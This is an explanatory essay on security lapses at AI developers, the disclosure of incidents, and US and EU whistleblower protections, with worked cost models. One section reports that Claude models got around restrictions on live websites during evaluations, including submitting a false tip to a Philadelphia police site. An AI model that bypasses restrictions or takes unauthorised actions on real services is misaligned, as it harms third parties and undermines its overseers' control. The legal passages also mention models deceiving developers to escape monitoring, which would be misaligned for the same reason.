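OpenAI made its main known security changes before the arrest. It hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer in October 2024. In August 2026 a senior product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company has also restricted access to sensitive work and begun regular security reviews of its internal tools, but there are no public dates for either. After the arrest and a request for comment from Reuters, it announced plans for its "next internal security sprint", which suggests that there had been others.

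The recording device therefore cannot explain the August reassignment, which came weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron had also broken into OpenAI's systems and reached its main code repository. These two events are the most likely causes, and both had exposed weaknesses similar to those staff had complained about for years. OpenAI's spokeswoman described the company's recent actions as evidence that its security programme was working.

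The arrest only partly supports the early warnings. Tighter control over code would not stop someone from hiding a microphone. But the court filing also alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers, which fits the complaint that too much information was open to too many people.

Lax security is an unusual subject for a warning because the company itself stands to lose its secrets. OpenAI had a strong selfish reason to listen, regardless of public opinion, but according to these employees it still moved slowly. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the threat of reputational damage might not have changed much, since executives were already prepared to risk losing the secrets.

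Secrecy about weak security is easier to defend than secrecy about an accident that harmed others, because a company that announces that its code is poorly protected invites people to steal it. While the warnings stayed internal, the company had this reason to keep quiet, and outsiders could not object to its silence. The arrest led to public criminal charges, which OpenAI could not have hidden. Judging whether publicity affected the repairs would require the dates of the warnings and of each fix. So far, the available evidence is mostly the recollections of unnamed people and a general defence from the company.

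Outsiders who reported flaws did somewhat better than employees. Stuckey first told the Hacktron researchers it was "pretty sad" that they had gone so far to demonstrate the weakness, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. A nonprofit that found a way to read a user's private chats on a compromised device got $500 and a fix, but only after one of its researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. The outsiders could publish what they had found, which may be why they got a response. They also reported specific bugs that an engineer could fix in days, while employees who wanted better monitoring of every test were asking for something that required far more resources.

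### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

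In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip did no harm because it went to spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Taken alone, the tip had a low r, because the police had already discarded it and would have had little reason to suspect an AI developer. Anthropic could have left this case out if it had cared only about exposure, so including it counts in its favour. But by October, developers in general had more incentive to disclose. Volunteers were searching the web for traces of stray agents, government websites keep logs, and OpenAI had just suffered for staying silent about the wiki. Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too, so one more admission would stand out less, which lowers D. Anthropic was also 17 days from filing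 to sell shares, when an undisclosed incident could have caused legal trouble as well as embarrassment.

The police were objecting to the delay, not to the disclosure itself. Such criticism does not discourage candour as long as a prompt report gets a milder reception than a late one, and journalists and officials have some control over that. But if a company that reports an accident gets worse headlines than a rival that hides one, D rises for every developer and more accidents will stay secret.

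It is unclear when someone at Anthropic first noticed the tip. This matters because the two-month delay could be a *detection lag*, the time before the company knows, or a *disclosure lag*, the time between knowing and telling. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to detect it and one more day to disclose it. For the wiki, the disclosure lag was at least several weeks. If Anthropic found the tip in September while searching old records and told the police at once, its monitoring was weak but it was honest about what it found. If an employee saw the tip in July and nobody acted, the case would look much more like the wiki. No staff warning about these tests seems to have become public, so it is also unclear whether Anthropic could have prevented the incident by listening to someone.

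## What legal protection adds to publicity

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring could do so without legal protection, but they would have needed it if the company had dismissed them for the emails, because nobody outside knew about the warnings at the time. A law against retaliation raises S, the legal cost in the inequality, which an employer can face without any press coverage.

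No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a patchwork of state laws, court-made rules and federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways. An AI researcher's protection therefore depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

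### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, which disclosures count, who may receive them, who must prove what, and what an employee gets after winning. Employees have no claim under the law if it doesn't cover them, their disclosure, or the person they told, however obvious the retaliation. The burden of proof and the remedy determine how much an employer stands to lose from a valid claim.

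Let s be the chance that a punished employee sues, w the chance that they win, A the award, and C the employer's cost of defending itself. Then

**S = s·(w·A + C)**

With the sceptical audience in the first invented example, punishment gains the employer $2 million and costs it $1.6 million in expected reputational damage. Suppose half of punished employees sue, the award is $2 million and the defence costs $0.5 million. If employees win one case in ten, the expected legal cost, S, is 0.5 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.5) = $0.35 million. The total cost is then $1.95 million, so punishment is still profitable. If a burden of proof more favourable to employees raises their success rate to three in ten, S rises to $0.55 million and the total to $2.15 million, so punishment is no longer profitable.

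Much of S in this example is the cost of defending the case, so a law can deter employers even when employees seldom win, as long as employees can afford to sue. This is why many statutes make a losing employer pay the employee's lawyers.

A lawsuit can also change q by making the employer's reasons and documents public. If the employee has agreed to private arbitration, however, the public may never see them.

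### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

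LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit coverage to a developer's safety team. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers. Its definition of who is covered also does not mention former staff, so it is unclear whether the law would stop a company from excluding a departed critic from a share sale.

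Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

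An employee can rarely estimate such harm precisely. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of SB 53's threshold, as would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. It adds that the law does not cover a cyberattack that a human tells a model to carry out. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reveals that a chatbot contributes to users' psychotic episodes. Such a chatbot endangers public health but probably does not pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

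Employees may also report breaches of the law's transparency rules, which are easier to identify. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of these rules to the government or to a manager. Kokotajlo complained in 2024 that developers had hardly any rules to break. The transparency rules partly address this by binding a developer to its own published promises. The developer can still weaken those promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

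In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could act on their own over long periods, and that this one could not, according to Fortune (2026). It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure that ability. An employee who agreed with the watchdog could have reported the concern to California's attorney general. The law would have protected them if they had reasonable cause for their belief, even if OpenAI turned out to be right.

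SB 53 protects covered employees only when they disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, even in an emergency. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, who have been among the people most interested in hearing from OpenAI's staff.

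Legal protection helps employees most through its burden of proof. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that almost nobody could prove that OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive who opposed erotica on ChatGPT was retaliation. SB 53 uses the same test as California's general whistleblower law: once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts don't attach a number to that phrase, but suppose it means 75% certainty. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the developer would have dismissed the employee anyway, the developer would win under the ordinary standard of more likely than not, but lose under SB 53.

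The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, or 0.01 in the invented example, where the employer gains 2. SB 53 mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but not damages, and lawyers disagree about whether employees can seek them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) that employees may pursue damages, and LawAI agrees. Damages could be large for a researcher who loses millions of dollars in equity, so whether they are available affects S far more than the fine does.

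A quick court order could matter more than either. A judge must grant temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether that relief is proper. The order stays in force during an appeal. Wells Fargo refused to obey OSHA's reinstatement order, but a company that defies a judge risks contempt of court. The order cannot prevent discipline for unrelated conduct, so the developer would probably argue that it disciplined the employee for that kind of conduct.

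The California Legislature also required large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share each quarter's reports with officers and directors, except those accused in them. This makes it harder for executives to avoid learning about a problem. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees, which will give outsiders their first official figures on AI whistleblowing.

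### Reports to the US securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to impede such reports breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had actually stopped from reporting. OpenAI defended itself publicly in 2024 by saying it had never taken back anyone's equity, but that would not have been enough by itself if its contracts had obstructed such reports.

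The penalties vary widely. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, paid $225,000 over its separation agreements, so the rule can apply to privately held AI developers too. In 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid $18 million over agreements it had asked clients to sign. A penalty that large might change a developer's behaviour, but $225,000 is less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

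The SEC rule covers a danger, however grave, only if the employee connects it to a securities violation, for example by showing that executives told investors a safety test had gone well when it had failed. As AI companies sell shares to the public, they make more statements to investors about risk, so employees will have more false statements to report.

Someone who reports to the SEC can also receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025. That averages about $5 million each, though a few huge awards raise the average. If people suffer retaliation after they report to the SEC, a separate federal law entitles them to reinstatement and double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this law doesn't cover those who complained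 only to their employer.

### The European Union's broader protection

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people and more ways of reporting than SB 53. According to Koivula and Koch, the people it protects include employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers. An outside evaluator under contract to a developer could therefore qualify for protection in the EU but not under SB 53.

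Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. Protection for these reports began on 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report a company for skipping that work before anyone is hurt. But the directive may not cover a danger that involves no breach of EU rules.

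European employees may report internally or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act in time. European rules on the burden of proof favor employees more than California's do. If an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had a justified reason.

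The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, accepts confidential reports through an online tool. The office promises to acknowledge reports within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns that don't involve a broken rule.

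Most frontier developers are American, and a researcher who trains models in San Francisco would probably struggle to use European employment law against a Californian employer. The EU rules may help a colleague in Dublin far more. Remedies also differ within the EU, because each member country writes its own law to implement the directive.

### Other states, Congress and federal override

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, seems to have no whistleblower section. But LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety, even when the danger threatens only one person. Illinois's general whistleblower law has covered good-faith reports of such dangers since January 2025. An AI employee who reports such a danger in either state may be better protected than one in California who falls outside SB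 53's definition.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would set a national minimum for whistleblower protection. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect them when they report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They would not need to show that 50 people might die for these reports to be protected.

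The bill would protect disclosures to managers and appropriate government officials, but not to the press or watchdog groups. An employee who won a case could get their job back, with double back pay. Bullock and Arnold value a clause that stops employers from using contracts to remove these rights. OpenAI's 2024 promise released its former staff from restrictive contract terms, but other developers could still write similar ones.

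| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's special protection | Employees responsible for serious AI risks | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of its transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, responsible colleagues |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law | Government, managers, responsible colleagues |
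| EU directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or authorities; sometimes the public |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC |
| Federal bill, not in force | Current and former staff, contractors | AI dangers, security weaknesses, federal violations | Managers and appropriate officials |

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was still pending in November and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026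 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a new version would probably still need Republican support.

Congress could also weaken existing protection. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The related FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to independent review. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would also have removed most of the three states' frontier rules.

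Whether such bills would end SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on their wording. The protection is in California's Labor Code, so a law that overrides only rules on building models might leave it in force. But if the state's transparency rules no longer applied, employees could not report breaches of them and would lose the more usable half of their protection. New federal duties could restore much of what they lost, because California's general whistleblower law also covers reports of federal violations. If nothing replaced the transparency rules, employees would have to prove a catastrophic danger to be protected.

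### Applying SB 53 to the dismissed OpenAI researchers

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang illustrate how these tests might work. This illustration is not a legal finding, and it assumes that California law governed their employment. Both sides agree that the three did safety work and had challenged ideas inside OpenAI, that Korbak was part of the team working with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry, and that OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information.

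All three probably count as covered employees, given their work on monitoring, alignment tests and safety cases. OpenAI could argue that one of them had no responsibility for critical safety incidents, but that would be awkward, since it calls such work essential.

Talking to METR would almost certainly not count as a protected disclosure. Neither METR, a private nonprofit, nor Ryan Greenblatt, whom it hired as a contractor, is a public authority or an OpenAI employee. Disclosures to METR's staff at Anthropic would probably not be protected either, despite their desks and company laptops. An employee who sent the same warning to METR and to California's attorney general could be protected only for the email to the attorney general, even if METR understood the problem better.

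That would not end the case, because the researchers had also raised concerns inside OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni shared Greenblatt's proposal on opaque model designs in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist. He also says he discussed his own version with a senior executive and a board member. The executive may well have had authority over him or the power to investigate. It is less certain that a single board member had either, since a board normally exercises its authority as a group.

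The content of these warnings is the weakest part of the possible claim. A proposal that the whole industry avoid a certain design may be wise without identifying a specific danger from OpenAI's activities. The researchers would have a stronger case if a dated message had named a particular model, explained how it might escape control, and connected this to deaths or damage on the scale the law requires. A message saying that OpenAI was breaking its published framework would also help. No message of either kind is public, but one may exist, since most of OpenAI's internal messages are private.

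If a court found that a report was protected, the researchers would then need evidence that it contributed to the dismissals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months and believed OpenAI dismissed him for this. Instructions to the investigators, managers' messages and the treatment of comparable staff could be much stronger evidence than his belief, which proves little.

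OpenAI would then have to explain what it has declined to explain in public, and meet the clear-and-convincing standard separately for each of the three. Mail logs showing that Wang repeatedly read an executive's messages without a good reason might be enough in her case, but they would not justify dismissing Korbak, so the three could get different results.

Korbak's best argument about METR might not depend on whistleblower protection. If OpenAI had told him to speak to METR, dismissing him for doing so looks like a pretext. SB 53 would help him only if the real reason was a protected report, so he could prove that OpenAI's explanation was false and still lose under that law.

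### Whether protection and rewards work

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies increases in state unemployment benefits, which reduce what workers lose if they are fired. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with regulators when benefits rose. This is good evidence that the expected cost of retaliation keeps some people silent, because benefit levels have little to do with how safe a particular workplace is. Slightly higher benefits would not matter much to an AI researcher with millions of dollars in equity, for whom the equivalent would be a guarantee that the company cannot take away or restrict that equity.

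Employees who sue for retaliation have often lost. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The labour agency OSHA found for employees in only 3.6% of the cases it decided, and administrative judges did so in 6.5% of appeals. The burden of proof was generous to employees and much the same as in SB 53, but it didn't help the many whose claims failed on legal points, such as a missed deadline or an employer the law didn't cover.

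These rates are about twenty years old, and they understate what employees got because they exclude settlements, which employers may offer when they expect to lose. But if employees won only 3.6% of cases in the earlier example, S would be about 0.29, of which 0.25 is the cost of defending the case, and punishment would again be worthwhile for the employer.

Winning may not repair a career either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* describes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla. He won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000, but remained unemployed. AIWI found that some change at the company followed in all six named cases it describes. However, it chose those cases from more than 70, so the pattern cannot predict what will happen to the next whistleblower.

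Cash rewards seem to have a larger effect on whether people report. In US healthcare, employees can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

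Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers a reward. One reason may be that rewards usually come out of fines, and a grave but lawful danger leads to no fine. SB 53 caps developers' penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share of one penalty would be at most $300,000, far less than the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo was prepared to lose.

### Weak claims and trade secrets

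Stronger protection gives some employees a reason to complain in bad faith. Someone who expects a poor review could file a safety report first and then call any discipline retaliation. The employer would need clear and convincing evidence to defend a justified dismissal, and might settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Like fear of bad publicity, the law may also lead managers to keep a careless worker, which could be dangerous in a safety job.

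Evidence from fraud cases suggests that the risk of rewards attracting worthless claims is manageable. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied court decisions that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives to sue over fraud against the government. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and the government chose to join a larger share of them. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen. But officials could screen those suits for evidence of fraud. A claim that a future AI model might escape control is much harder to screen, and few officials have the expertise to do it.

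The objection about trade secrets is stronger in AI than in most industries, because model designs are valuable to competitors. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors without punishment. They answer that the federal bill protects only reports made to appropriate officials or inside the company. SB 53 has similar limits. It also exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

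These limits would leave a leak to The Information or to a rival unprotected, which answers most of the objection. Government offices do get hacked and officials leak, but a developer that already trusts thousands of its own staff with its code has a weak case against letting one more investigator see part of it. The limits also hurt employees, because they would not protect someone who took a warning to the evaluators and journalists most likely to understand it quickly.

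### How law and publicity affect each other

Scandals helped produce these laws. Bullock and Arnold credit the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers with convincing employees, commentators and lawmakers that existing law had gaps, which led to the federal bill. The link is less clear in California. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic AI harms in 2024 and then appointed a working group. The state would probably have regulated frontier models eventually without the exit papers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also acknowledges that the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on legislation is unknown.

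Once in force, a law applies even to companies that care little about criticism. By June 2026, xAI had still not published its reporting policy, despite campaigns and poor grades. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so xAI's combination with SpaceX has probably made it a large developer, which must run an anonymous reporting channel. The law does not require xAI to publish the policy, so outsiders would still depend on staff or regulators to learn how well the channel works.

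Lawsuits can also create publicity. Few people had heard of Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI until he sued. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, he is seeking compensatory and punitive damages and says he forfeited equity when he was dismissed. A confidential settlement would compensate him but keep the evidence from the public.

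California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so it can act on the danger without proving that OpenAI retaliated against anyone.

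The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. If the state is right, an employee who knows what OpenAI left out could be more useful than another subpoena. California law would protect an employee who told the attorney general about a violation, but the employee would have to trust that protection enough to risk their job.
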